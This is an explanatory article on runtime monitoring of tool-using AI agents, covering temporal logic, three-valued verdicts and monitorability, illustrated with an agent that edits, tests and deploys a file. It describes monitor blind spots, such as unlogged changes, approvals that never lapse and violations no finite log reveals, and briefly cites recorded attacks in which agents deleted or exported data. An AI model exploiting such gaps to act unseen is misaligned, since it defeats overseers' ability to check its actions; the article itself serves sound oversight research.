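# What a runtime monitor can decide when part of an agent's environment is unobserved

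## Runs, temporal properties and monitors

Runtime verification checks a computer system by reading what it does as it runs. Someone first states, in a formal language, how the system should behave over time. Software then turns that statement into a monitor, a program that reads the system's events one at a time and gives a verdict on whether they agree with the statement. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor loosely, as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The monitor can follow the system live (online monitoring) or work through a stored record (offline monitoring).

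*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the field under its present name to a 2001 workshop, though people had monitored programs for much longer. It divides the work into three steps: specify the behaviour, generate a monitor from the specification, and connect the monitor to the system. The last step determines which events reach the monitor.

Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which takes a mathematical model of a system and examines every execution the model allows. Model checking gives a far stronger result when it works, but it needs a faithful model, and the number of states to search often explodes. A monitor can work without a model. It checks whether the one execution that actually occurred belongs to the set of correct ones. This often takes much less computation, but the verdict doesn't cover any other execution. Testing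 also looks at single executions, but there an engineer picks the inputs in advance, whereas a monitor works with whatever inputs occur. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a kind of passive testing. They see a particular use for it where a program's behaviour depends heavily on an environment that nobody can describe precisely. An AI agent that works on files other people can edit depends on such an environment.

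### Agents, tool calls and the environment

A language-model agent is a language model with the means to act. The program around the model offers it a set of tools, and the model chooses which to call, with what arguments and in what order. Such agents read mailboxes, move money and edit shared documents, as Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each tool call is a request to another program, which carries it out or fails to, and sends back a reply. In their account a monitor can read the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. The model's internal reasoning stays out of view. (AI safety researchers also use the word "monitorability" for how readable a model's written reasoning is, which is a different matter from whether a monitor can decide a property.)

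The environment is everything the agent acts on, including what other people and programs change in it. A log of tool calls records only requests and replies. Suppose the agent asks a tool to run the tests on a file, and the tool replies that they all passed. The log now contains good evidence about the file as it was at that moment. A colleague then saves a new version from her own editor. She makes no tool call, so the latest entry about the file is still the passing test. The log may reveal the change if the agent reads the file again, but if the agent goes straight to deployment, the log may never show it. Even a logged edit establishes only that the agent asked for the edit and that the tool reported success.

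### Runs, logs and properties

A run is everything that happens, in order, whether or not anyone records it. A log is the sequence of events the monitor reads. Much of the literature uses "trace" for both, which causes no problems as long as the monitor observes every event.

An invented example will serve from here on. A software agent tests, edits and deploys a file that others may also change. Exactly one event occurs at each step, and there are four kinds:

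- t: the tests pass
- w: the agent edits the file through a logged tool
- x: something unlogged changes the file, such as a colleague or a scheduled job
- d: the agent deploys the file

The log records t, w and d but not x. Choosing an alphabet is part of the specification, as Bartocci and colleagues stress, because a property can refer only to events that someone has chosen to distinguish. This alphabet has no letters for file reads or chat messages because the rule below ignores them. Allowing only one event per step also implicitly assumes that a step cannot be both a deployment and an edit.

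A log can omit x in two ways. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, works mainly with synchronous observation, in which every step of the run gives the observer something, even if only a blank. The run t x d would then appear as t, blank, d, and the blank would reveal x, because x is the only hidden event in the example. Under asynchronous observation, steps with no visible content leave no entry, so the same run yields the log t d. The example uses asynchronous observation because a tool-call log records tool calls and has no empty slots for what happens between them.

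A property is a set of infinite runs, the ones that count as correct. Every log is finite and every agent session ends, but *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defends the use of infinite runs on the ground that the system's behaviour continues after observation stops. Some versions of temporal logic are defined on finite runs, but they treat the run as complete. A monitor halfway through a session has observed only a finite prefix, and the verdict may depend on how the run continues.

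### Linear temporal logic

The usual language for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at a position in a run. The simplest formulas are names of events. For example, d is true at position i if the event there is a deployment. The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∨ (or), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) combine formulas, and temporal operators let a formula's truth at one position depend on other positions.

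For the future, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, take two operators as basic and derive the others. Write φ and ψ for any formulas:

- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some k ≥ i, and φ is true at every j with i ≤ j < k.

"Eventually", F φ, abbreviates true U φ. "Always", G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, meaning that no step from now on makes φ false. Weak until, φ W ψ, is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so ψ may never come, provided that φ then holds for ever. "Since" is the mirror image of until:

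- φ S ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some k ≤ i, and φ is true at every j with k < j ≤ i.

"Once", O φ, abbreviates true S φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position.

| Operator | Reading | Example with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| G | always, from now on | G ¬x: nothing unlogged ever changes the file |
| F | now or at some later step | F d: the agent deploys sooner or later |
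| X | at the next step | G(w → X t): a passing test directly follows every edit |
| U | until, and the second condition must come | ¬d U t: a test passes at some point, with no deployment before it |
| W | until, but the second condition may never come | ¬d W t: no deployment comes before the first passing test, if there is one |
| S | since | ¬w S t: a test has passed, and the agent has not edited since |
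| O | now or at some earlier step | G(d → O t): every deployment has a passing test somewhere before it |

"Next" needs care because its meaning depends on how finely the run is divided into events. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose green should be followed by red. If a press of the pedestrian button is recorded between the two, a formula with "next" fails even though the lights behaved correctly.

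Kekatos and colleagues used "once" to write a rule that every destructive action, such as a deletion, needs an approval at some earlier point. They checked tool calls recorded from a collection of attacks on agents using MonPoly, an existing monitor for a richer logic that also handles data values and clock times. In one recording, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool that confirms deletions, and deleted. The researchers' translation dropped the two read-only calls and left an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly reported no violation. In another recording, the agent exported data with no approval anywhere in the log, and MonPoly reported a violation of the corresponding rule for exports.

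An approval under "once" never lapses, which is too permissive for the deployment example. In the run t w d, the agent tests the file, changes it, and deploys the changed version. This run satisfies G(d → O t) because a test passed before the deployment. A sensible release rule should reject the run, and "since" can express such a rule.

### Safety and co-safety

"A bad state never occurs" is a safety property. Amjad and colleagues point out that a monitor checking it can stop observing as soon as a bad state occurs, because the violation is irrevocable. "A good state eventually occurs" is a co-safety property, and a monitor checking it can stop as soon as a good state occurs. More generally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a step after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it reaches a step after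 which no continuation can violate it.

G ¬x is a safety property and F d is a co-safety property. The weak until formula ¬d W t is a safety property, because the only way to violate it is to deploy before any test has passed, and that happens at a particular step. The strong until formula ¬d U t is a co-safety property, because once a test has passed with no deployment before it, the formula holds however the run continues. It is not also a safety property. An agent that edits for ever and never tests violates it, but the violation is not certain at any step, since a passing test could still come next.

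Some everyday requirements belong to neither class. An example is G(w → F t), which requires that every edit is eventually followed by a passing test. After any finite beginning, the agent might keep passing tests for ever, which satisfies the formula, or keep editing for ever without passing a test, which violates it.

### Property D and a monitor for it

The release rule for the example, property D from here on, is

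G(d → (¬(w ∨ x) S t))

or, in words, every deployment follows a passing test with no change to the file since. Take a deployment at position i and look backwards. There must be a t somewhere before it, and between that t and the deployment neither w nor x may occur. A deployment with no passing test before it violates D outright. Bollig uses a stricter "since" that ignores the current position and looks only at earlier ones, but for D the difference vanishes, because a step that is a deployment is neither a test nor a change.

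D has the form "always" followed by a condition on the past. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the properties of this form are exactly the safety properties. So any violation of D happens at a definite step, which is the first deployment of a file that has changed since its last passing test or has never passed one.

A monitor that sees the whole run can store one bit instead of the history, because "since" obeys a recurrence: φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The bit is 1 when the file as it stands has passed its tests. It starts at 0. A t sets it to 1, a w or an x sets it to 0, and a d leaves it unchanged. If a d arrives while the bit is 0, the monitor reports a violation.

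| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | t | d | w | t | d | x | d |
| Bit after the event | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment meets the condition | | yes | | | yes | | no |

Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, gave an algorithm that turns any past-time LTL formula into a monitor whose running time is proportional to the number of events and whose memory use does not grow with that number. Both also depend on the size of the formula. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) also relies on the fact that an operator such as "since", without a time limit, can be evaluated from only the current input and the operator's own state from the previous step.

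Formulas about the future take more work. Bauer and colleagues translate an LTL formula and its negation into automata and combine the two into a single finite-state machine that reads events and outputs a verdict. Their example is the requirement that a C++ program not start a thread before it has finished initialising, written ¬spawn U init, which has the same form as ¬d U t. The monitor has three states. It begins in a state that outputs "inconclusive", then moves to one that outputs "true" if initialisation finishes first or one that outputs "false" if a thread starts first. In the worst case, the size of such a machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but almost all the monitors they built for a standard collection of specification patterns from practice had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

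The difficulty is in knowing when to update the bit, not in writing D or computing its verdict. The bit has to drop to 0 at step 6 of the table, but the log of that run is t d w t d d, the same as if the agent had deployed the same tested file twice.

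## What a monitor can say before a run has ended

A run is hard to judge because some changes are hidden and because the run is still going on. Suppose for now that the log records every event, including x. The log still covers only the beginning of an infinite run, and the monitor has to judge the whole run from that beginning alone.

### Three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues defined a three-valued version of linear temporal logic for this situation, called LTL3. It has the same formulas as ordinary LTL but evaluates them on finite logs. Write u for the log so far and σ for an infinite sequence of further events, so that uσ is a whole run. The verdict on a formula φ after u is

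- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no σ
- inconclusive, written ?, if uσ satisfies φ for some σ and violates it for others

Here σ ranges over all infinite sequences of events. These include even a continuation in which the agent only edits the file forever, because the monitor has no model of the agent that would exclude it.

For F d ("the agent deploys sooner or later") the verdict is ? until the first deployment and true from then on. For G ¬x it is ? until the first unlogged change and false from then on. Property D, which requires every deployment to follow a passing test with no change since, behaves like G ¬x. After the log t d the verdict is ?, even though the deployment was fine, because the agent may next edit the file and deploy it untested. That continuation is always possible, so the verdict on D can never become true. Because an LTL3 verdict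 concerns the whole run, someone who wants to know whether the latest deployment was in order needs a per-event verdict, which the one-bit monitor for D supplies.

The run will either satisfy the formula or violate it, so ? describes the monitor's information, not a third outcome. For Bollig, the verdict is true when an observer knows that the property holds, false when she knows that it doesn't, and ? when she knows neither. Amjad and colleagues treat ? as the absence of a truth value, a placeholder until the log contains enough to determine one.

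A monitor cannot always compute a formula's verdict from the verdicts of its parts. Before any event has occurred, both halves of F t ∨ F ¬t have the verdict ?, but the whole formula is true, because the first event will either be a passing test or not. Both halves of F t ∨ F d also have the verdict ?, but here the whole formula does too, because the agent might edit for ever. So no truth table for "or" can give the right result for ? ∨ ? in both cases. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 has no inductive definition, which would build the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts.

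In *Definitive Set Semantics for LTL3* (2024), Amjad and colleagues show that the conclusion holds only if each part contributes a single truth value. In their version, each part contributes the set of all runs and beginnings of runs on which it has a given answer. For "or", they take the union of the two sets and add every finite beginning whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. With F t ∨ F ¬t, this adds the empty log, which is in neither part's set. They checked the proofs by computer.

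### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A finite log u is a good prefix for a property if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the property, and a bad prefix if every infinite continuation violates it. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced both terms in 2001. The LTL3 verdict is true exactly on the good prefixes and false exactly on the bad ones.

A definite verdict is permanent. Let u be a good prefix and let v be any finite sequence of events that follows it. For any infinite continuation σ of uv, the run uvσ is also a continuation of u, so it satisfies the property because u is good. Since this holds for every σ, uv is also a good prefix. The proof for bad prefixes is the same with "violates" in place of "satisfies". The proof assumes that new events are added at the end of the log. If a late entry is inserted in the middle, the new log is not a continuation of the old one.

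A definite verdict is permanent, so the monitor can stop reading once it reaches one. An inconclusive verdict can also be permanent, and Bauer and colleagues added a third kind of prefix for that case. They call a log u ugly if no finite sequence of further events would turn it into a good or a bad prefix.

The formula X t ∨ G F t shows that a monitor can output ? both when later events could settle the verdict and when none can. It requires that either the second event is a passing test or passing tests occur infinitely often. After one event the verdict is ?, and a passing test at the next step would make it true. If the second event is something else, the formula holds only if passing tests occur infinitely often. No finite log can settle that, so the log is now ugly, meaning that no further events can lead to a definite verdict, and the monitor continues to output ?. The outputs alone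 don't distinguish the two cases, but inspecting the monitor does, because no state with a definite output is reachable from an ugly prefix. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

### Impartiality and anticipation

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) state two requirements, impartiality and anticipation, for how a verdict should treat the unknown future. Under impartiality, a monitor may give the verdict true only if no infinite continuation would violate the property, and false only if none would satisfy it. Under anticipation, the monitor must give the verdict true as soon as every infinite continuation would satisfy the property, and false as soon as every one would violate it. LTL3 meets both requirements by definition.

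A monitor with only two verdicts can't be impartial, because it has to output one of them while the answer is still undecided. Suppose a monitor for D outputs "true" until D is violated. After t d it outputs "true". The agent then edits the file and deploys it again, and after t d w d the monitor has to switch to "false". The deployment at step 2 was in order, but the verdict was premature because it was supposed to cover the whole run. A monitor for F d that outputs "false" until the agent deploys makes the opposite mistake.

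Anticipation fails if the monitor treats the log so far as a finished run. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* gives the example X true, which requires only that there be a next event. Every infinite run satisfies this formula, but a finished run of one event has no next event, so the formula is false under the two-valued reading. Both halves of X t ∨ X ¬t are also false on a one-event log, even though the next event will certainly be either a passing test or something else.

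Some monitors miss the earliest verdict because they work from the wording of the formula. Consider G(¬w ∨ X false). It permits an edit only if "false" holds at the next step, which is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G ¬w and a single edit is already a bad prefix. A monitor that works through the formula piece by piece records after the edit that "false" must hold next, and reports the violation only when another event arrives. With G(¬w ∨ F false), which is also equivalent to G ¬w, it waits forever for "false" to hold and never reports the violation. Bauer and colleagues found that several published algorithms search only for what Kupferman and Vardi called informative prefixes, those on which the failure can be shown by working through the formula's syntax.

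A similar condition applies to formula progression, a popular technique. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives the LTL3 verdicts if the program's simplifier is powerful enough to recognise, for instance, that F false can never hold.

### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues' construction for LTL3 avoids the problem by checking continuations directly. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite runs. Such a machine may have several moves for the same event, and it accepts a run if some sequence of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.

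1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs satisfying φ, and translate ¬φ into one that accepts the runs violating φ.
2. For each state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite run at all if it started there. This is the emptiness check. A state passes if it can reach a loop that contains an accepting state, and a standard graph search finds all such states in linear time. Call them live.
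3. Reinterpret each automaton as a machine for finite logs, with the live states as its accepting states. The first machine now accepts a log u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies φ. The second accepts u exactly when some continuation violates φ.
4. Make both machines deterministic. Each new state is a set of old ones, namely all the states the old machine could be in after the log so far.
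5. Run the two deterministic machines side by side, which gives their product. If the machine for ¬φ has no live state left, no continuation can violate φ and the output is true. If the machine for φ has none left, the output is false. If both still have one, the output is ?.
6. Merge states that behave alike, which yields the smallest possible monitor.

The two machines can't both run out of live states, because every infinite continuation satisfies either φ or ¬φ. The emptiness check ensures anticipation. In an automaton for G(¬w ∨ F false), an edit may lead to a state that still has transitions but from which the automaton accepts nothing. The check excludes this state from the live ones, so the output changes to false at the edit.

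The doubly exponential worst case comes from steps 1 and 4, each of which can increase the size exponentially. For a formula of length n, the number of automaton states can be exponential in n, and the number of sets of those states can be exponential in that number, so the monitor can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Kupferman and Vardi proved a doubly exponential lower bound for the worst case, so no method of building a single deterministic machine can avoid it. Bauer and colleagues attribute results with lower complexity, such as Havelund and Rosu's for past-time formulas, to a smaller language, longer formulas, or several cooperating machines. Their own implementation avoids the second exponential increase by storing the automata from step 3 and tracking the set of states each could be in, instead of building the deterministic machines in advance.

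### A monitor for deletions

One example is the rule that no deletion may come before the first approval, written (¬delete) W approve. Equivalently, every deletion must have an approval somewhere before it, which is the form that Kekatos and colleagues wrote with "once". In this example, exactly one event happens at each step, either approve, delete, or read, where read stands for everything else.

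The automaton for the rule has two states. In "waiting" it stays there on a read, moves to "approved" on an approval, and has no move on a deletion. In "approved" it stays there on every event. Both states are accepting because weak until allows the agent to wait forever. The automaton for the negation also has two states. In "no breach yet" it stays there on a read, moves to "breach" on a deletion, and has no move on an approval. In "breach" it stays there on every event. Only "breach" is accepting, since a run that never contains a deletion does not violate the rule.

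All four states pass the emptiness check. "No breach yet" isn't accepting itself, but a deletion leads from it to "breach", where the automaton can loop for ever. Both automata are already deterministic apart from the missing moves, so step 4 only adds an empty set for the case in which a machine has nowhere to go. The product then has three reachable states:

| State for the rule | State for its negation | Output | On read | On approve | On delete |
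|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | no breach yet | ? | stay | go to row 2 | go to row 3 |
| approved | none | true | stay | stay | stay |
| none | breach | false | stay | stay | stay |

On three short logs, the monitor produces these verdicts:

| Log | At the start | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, read, read | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| read, approve, delete | ? | ? | true | true |
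| read, delete, approve | ? | ? | false | false |

In the second log, the verdict becomes true at the approval, before the agent has deleted anything, because an approval under this rule never lapses and so no continuation can break the rule. The verdict does not show that a person agreed to the deletion that followed. In the third log, the late approval does not change the verdict. The ? in the first log means that an unapproved deletion could still happen. It is not evidence that one will, or that the agent has been careful so far.

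Replacing weak until with strong until, (¬delete) U approve, yields the same monitor. The two formulas disagree only about runs that contain neither an approval nor a deletion, and after any finite log with neither event, either could still come next. An LTL3 monitor therefore does not alert a team that requires an eventual approval if the approval never comes and nothing is deleted.

### Presumptive verdicts

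For many requirements, an LTL3 monitor can only output ?. An example is G(a → F b), the general form of the earlier requirement G(w → F t) that a passing test eventually follow every edit. No finite log can show whether it holds or fails, so its monitor has a single state and always outputs ?. In Bauer and colleagues' trial on specification patterns, 43 of the 97 formulas produced a one-state monitor of this kind (the paper also gives the figure as 44).

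Someone watching the agent would still like to know whether an edit is waiting for its test. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* presents a logic, RV-LTL, that splits the verdict ? into "presumably true" and "presumably false". When LTL3 gives true or false, RV-LTL gives the same verdict. When LTL3 gives ?, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as though the run had stopped at the latest event and puts "presumably" in front of the result. An RV-LTL monitor runs an LTL3 monitor alongside a monitor that evaluates the formula on the finite run so far.

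For G(a → F b), the verdict is "presumably false" whenever some a has had no b since, and "presumably true" otherwise. On the log w t w, it goes from presumably false to presumably true and back. Presumptive verdicts, unlike definite ones, can therefore change, and an operator who shuts down the agent at every "presumably false" would stop it at every edit. The advantage over LTL3 is that a property and its negation always receive opposite verdicts, whereas in LTL3 both can be ? at once.

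After an edit, "presumably false" means that the requirement would fail if nothing more happened. "Presumably" does not express a likelihood here, because the calculation uses no probabilities. The verdict does not indicate whether the test is late or whether the agent usually runs one.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider criticise RV-LTL because it can output "presumably true" after every finite prefix of a run that violates the property. One formula of the kind they discuss is F G t ∨ F G w, which requires that from some point on the agent only passes tests (t) or only edits (w). If the agent alternates between t and w forever, the run satisfies neither half of the formula. RV-LTL still outputs "presumably true" at every step, because if the run stopped there, the last event would count as a point from which only t, or only w, occurs. The negation of the formula is "presumably false" at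 every step, though the run satisfies it. Morgenstern and colleagues propose truth values that indicate what kind of infinite continuation the property still needs. The problem doesn't arise in this form for G(a → F b), because a run violates that formula only if some a is never followed by b, and the verdict then stays "presumably false" from that a onwards.

### When an agent's episode ends

An agent's episode does end at some point. The task is finished, or the surrounding program stops it. At that moment the log is a completed run of the episode, and a logic for finite runs can answer yes or no. Bauer and colleagues use the version by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, which they call FLTL and which also supplies the finite reading inside RV-LTL. Its rules differ from those of ordinary LTL only at the end of the log:

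- X φ is false at the last event, because there is no next one. A second operator, weak next, is true there.
- F φ is true only if φ holds at some event before the log ends.
- G φ is true if φ holds at every event that the log contains.

Some equivalences that hold on infinite runs fail under these rules. For example, "not next φ" and "next not φ" mean the same on an infinite run, but at the last event of a finite run, X φ and X ¬φ are both false, so ¬X φ is true while X ¬φ is false. An engineer who simplifies a formula using the rules for infinite runs may therefore change the answer. FLTL also has no value for an empty log. Cindy Eisner and colleagues define an alternative with a weak variant, in which the empty log satisfies every formula, and a strong variant, in which it satisfies none.

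The table compares the three logics at the last event of some short logs. The finite-trace answer supposes that the episode has ended there.

| Formula | Log | LTL3 | RV-LTL | Finite-trace LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(w → F t) | w, t | ? | presumably true | yes |
| G(w → F t) | w, t, w | ? | presumably false | no |
| (¬delete) W approve | read, read | ? | presumably true | yes |
| (¬delete) U approve | read, read | ? | presumably false | no |
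| (¬delete) W approve | read, delete | false | false | no |
| X true | read | true | true | no |

Weak and strong until, which no LTL3 monitor can separate here, now receive different answers because the episode contained no unapproved deletion but also no approval. RV-LTL applies LTL3 first because the finite reading can give the opposite answer even when every continuation gives the same one, as the last row shows.

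A "no" for G(w → F t) means that no passing test followed the last edit within the episode. If a scheduled job runs the tests an hour later and they pass, the "no" remains correct, even though the edit was eventually tested. A "yes" also covers only the episode, not the agent's next session or a colleague's overnight changes to the file. Either answer depends on whoever decides that the episode is over. If the agent is only waiting for a reply and resumes the next morning, the log didn't record a completed run, and the answer was as premature as any other two-valued monitor's.

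## Which properties can be decided when every event is seen

Before running a monitor, a team can work out whether it could ever output anything definite. For G(w → F t), which requires a passing test after every edit, the monitor outputs ? whatever the agent does. For property D it can at least output "false". Researchers call a property monitorable if its monitor has a good enough prospect of reaching a definite verdict, and they disagree about what counts as good enough. The log still records every event here, including x, and any event may follow any other. (Assumptions about the system can change which properties are monitorable.)

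### One definition, read in two ways

In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks published the definition of monitorability that most later work cites. A log determines a property if it is a good or bad prefix for that property. A property is monitorable after a log s if adding some finite sequence of events r to s gives a log sr that determines the property. The definition concerns a property and a log together, which people often overlook, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues remark in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*.

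Whether a property counts as monitorable depends on which logs must have a determining continuation. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require one after every log, which means that the property has no ugly prefix. Weak monitorability requires one after at least one log. A log followed by its determining continuation is a good or bad prefix, and any such prefix is a determining continuation of the empty log, so a property is weakly monitorable exactly when it has at least one good or bad prefix.

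Many papers credit the every-log version to Pnueli and Zaks. Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks meant weak monitorability, because they called a property non-monitorable only if there was no log after which it was monitorable. The every-log version has nonetheless become standard, and "monitorable" without a qualifier refers to it from here on.

The formula X t ∨ G F t is weakly monitorable but not monitorable, because it has both good and ugly prefixes.

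### Why safety and co-safety properties are monitorable

Let P be a safety property and u any log. If every continuation of u satisfies P, then u is a good prefix. Otherwise some infinite sequence σ makes the run uσ violate P. Because P is a safety property, this run has a bad prefix. If the bad prefix is longer than u, it is a continuation of u that determines P. If it is no longer than u, then u is also bad, because every extension of a bad prefix is bad. In each case u has a determining continuation, and since u was arbitrary, P is monitorable.

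The same argument covers co-safety properties, because the negation of a co-safety property is a safety property. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes, so the same logs decide a property and its negation.

Bollig notes that monitorable formulas stay monitorable under negation and "and", so they also stay monitorable under "or". If φ and ψ are monitorable, any log can be extended until it determines φ, then extended further until it determines ψ. The second extension does not change the verdict on φ, so both verdicts are definite, and together they determine the verdict on φ ∧ ψ.

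Some properties are neither safety nor co-safety. An example is G ¬x ∧ F d, which requires that no unlogged change to the file (x) ever occurs and that the agent eventually deploys (d). An agent that only ever edits violates this property, but no step establishes the violation, because the agent could still deploy later. If the agent deploys once and x never occurs, the run satisfies the property, but no step establishes that either, because x could always come next.

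### Recurrence, response and deadlines

The formula G F p requires p to occur infinitely often. After any log, the run might continue with p forever, which satisfies the formula, or with some other event forever, which violates it. So G F p has no good or bad prefix and isn't even weakly monitorable.

A monitor also cannot decide the response property G(a → F b), because any finite log can be followed by b forever, which satisfies the property, or by a forever, which violates it.

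A monitor can never decide "always (a → F b)" because of the "always" at the front. Without it, a → F b requires a b only if the first event of the run is a. The monitor can declare it true at once if that event is not a, and otherwise at the first b, so it is a co-safety property.

Adding a deadline also removes the difficulty. The formula F≤k b means "b now or within the next k steps" and abbreviates b ∨ X b ∨ … with up to k nested X's. A run that violates G(a → F≤k b) contains an a at some position i and no b from position i to position i + k. Once event i + k has occurred, no later event can undo the violation. Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, so the formula is a safety property and hence monitorable.

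Its monitor counts the steps since the oldest a that still lacks a b. A b clears the count, and the monitor reports a violation when the count reaches k. It needs k + 2 states: one for "nothing pending", one for each count from 0 to k − 1, and one for "violated". Here is a run of the agent with the rule that a passing test must follow every edit within three steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
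|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | w | t | w | d | w | d |
| Steps since the oldest edit with no test after it | 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verdict | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | false |

The deadline changes the requirement. If a passing test comes at step 7, the run so far has broken the three-step rule but not G(w → F t), so "false" means only that no passing test came in time. The monitor for the deadline version also never outputs "true", because the agent can always make another edit and leave it untested. This monitor counts events rather than minutes, so if the agent hangs after an edit and no events arrive, the count stops. To check a time limit, the monitor needs clock ticks among the events or a logic that handles clock times.

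### Eight formulas

In the table, exactly one of the events p, q and r occurs at each step. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) classifies G p, F p, p U r (written with different letters) and G F p. The other rows follow from the definitions.

| Formula | Safety or co-safety? | Monitorable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | safety | yes | A q or an r at any step makes it false. |
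| F p | co-safety | yes | A p at any step makes it true. |
| X p | both | yes | The second event settles it either way. |
| G F p | neither | no | After any log, p for ever satisfies it and q for ever violates it. |
| F G p | neither | no | The same two continuations are always open. |
| X p ∨ G F p | neither | only weakly | A p at step 2 makes it true. Otherwise only G F p is left, which no log can settle. |
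| p U r | co-safety | yes | The first event other than p decides it: r makes it true and q makes it false. |
| F p ∨ G r | neither | yes | A p at any step makes it true. It can never become false, because p could still come. |

The formula p U r can receive either verdict, but a run consisting only of p violates it without ever reaching one.

The last row depends on the event q. If p and r were the only events, a run without p would consist entirely of r, so every run would satisfy F p ∨ G r and the monitor would output "true" before reading anything. Aceto and colleagues also stress that monitorability can depend on the alphabet. Adding a new kind of event to a log format can therefore change a policy's classification even if its wording stays the same.

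Chen and colleagues ran their tool on the 97 specification patterns that Bauer and colleagues had used. It classified 55 as monitorable and 42 as non-monitorable. Among the monitorable patterns, 40 can only become false, 6 can only become true, and 9 can become either. Programmers often attach code to each verdict, and Chen and colleagues point out that for the 40, any code attached to "true" will never run. The two classifications differ on one formula, which Bauer and colleagues, working by hand, had counted as non-monitorable.

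### Rival classes and one policy

To compare the rival definitions, take a policy for the agent that says: after every edit a passing test must come, and the agent must not deploy before it does. In LTL this is

G(w → (¬d U t))

and from here on it is the retest policy. Property D forbids deploying an edited file without a new test, but never requires the agent to run one. The retest policy requires both. An agent can break it by editing and then deploying without a test in between, which happens at a definite step. It can also break it by editing and never passing a test again, which never becomes certain. No log is a good prefix, because an edit followed directly by a deployment could always come next. For the same reason every log has a bad continuation, so the retest policy is monitorable, and of course weakly monitorable too.

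Klaus Havelund and Doron Peled classify properties by how often a finite log is enough to decide them. Gorostiaga and Sánchez restate the scheme in *General Monitorability of Totally Ordered Verdict Domains*. A property is always finitely refutable if every violating run has a bad prefix, sometimes finitely refutable if only some do, and never finitely refutable if none does. Always, sometimes and never finitely satisfiable are defined in the same way, using satisfying runs and good prefixes. Always finitely refutable properties are also called safety properties, and always finitely satisfiable ones are also called co-safety properties.

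The retest policy is sometimes finitely refutable and never finitely satisfiable. This description is more useful than the word "monitorable", because the reader can tell from it that the monitor will not report some violations and will never report that the policy is satisfied. However, such a description does not determine whether a property is monitorable. Both X p ∨ G F p and F p ∨ G r are sometimes finitely satisfiable and never finitely refutable, but only F p ∨ G r is monitorable.

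Aceto and colleagues start from what a user can expect of the monitor. They require the monitor to base any definite verdict on a finite log and never withdraw it. As they add stronger guarantees, fewer properties have a monitor that meets them.

| Guarantee | What the monitor must do | Properties with such a monitor | Retest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | never give a wrong definite verdict | all | yes |
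| Informative | be sound and reach a definite verdict on at least one run | the weakly monitorable ones | yes |
| Persistently informative | be sound and, after every log, still have some continuation that leads to a definite verdict | the monitorable ones | yes |
| Violation-complete | be sound and report every violating run | safety properties | no: it misses an agent that only edits |
| Satisfaction-complete | be sound and confirm every satisfying run | co-safety properties | no: it never confirms any run |
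| Complete | be sound, violation-complete and satisfaction-complete | on infinite runs, those that are both safety and co-safety | no |

Every property has a sound monitor, because a program that always outputs ? is never wrong. Soundness is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will ever give a verdict the user can act on.

When there are finitely many kinds of event, complete monitors exist for properties that look a bounded number of steps ahead, such as X p, and only for those. This is because a property that is both safety and co-safety has a fixed number of steps within which every run is decided. If there were no such number, there would be undecided logs of every length, and these would form an infinite tree in which each log has only finitely many one-step extensions. By König's lemma, the tree would contain an infinite branch, which is a run that never receives a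 verdict. But every run either satisfies the property or violates it, and in both cases some finite prefix is enough to decide it, so no such run can exist.

In Aceto and colleagues' setting, where a run may also stop at any point, even X p cannot be decided. The empty log is then a finished run, so a complete monitor must give a verdict on it before any event arrives. Because that verdict is final, the monitor can decide only properties that hold on all runs or on none.

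Yliès Falcone and colleagues relax the ban on withdrawing verdicts. In one of their definitions, a monitor may output "currently true" or "currently false" when it has no definite verdict, much as RV-LTL does. Every property, including the retest policy, then counts as monitorable. Aceto and colleagues object that this definition guarantees nothing beyond soundness. For F G p, for example, such a monitor always has an output, but no sound monitor can ever reach a definite verdict.

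### Monitorable but undecided

The standard definition of monitorability requires only that a verdict stay possible. In Bollig's wording, from every log "a definitive verdict may eventually be reached". A monitor may therefore never reach one on any run that actually occurs.

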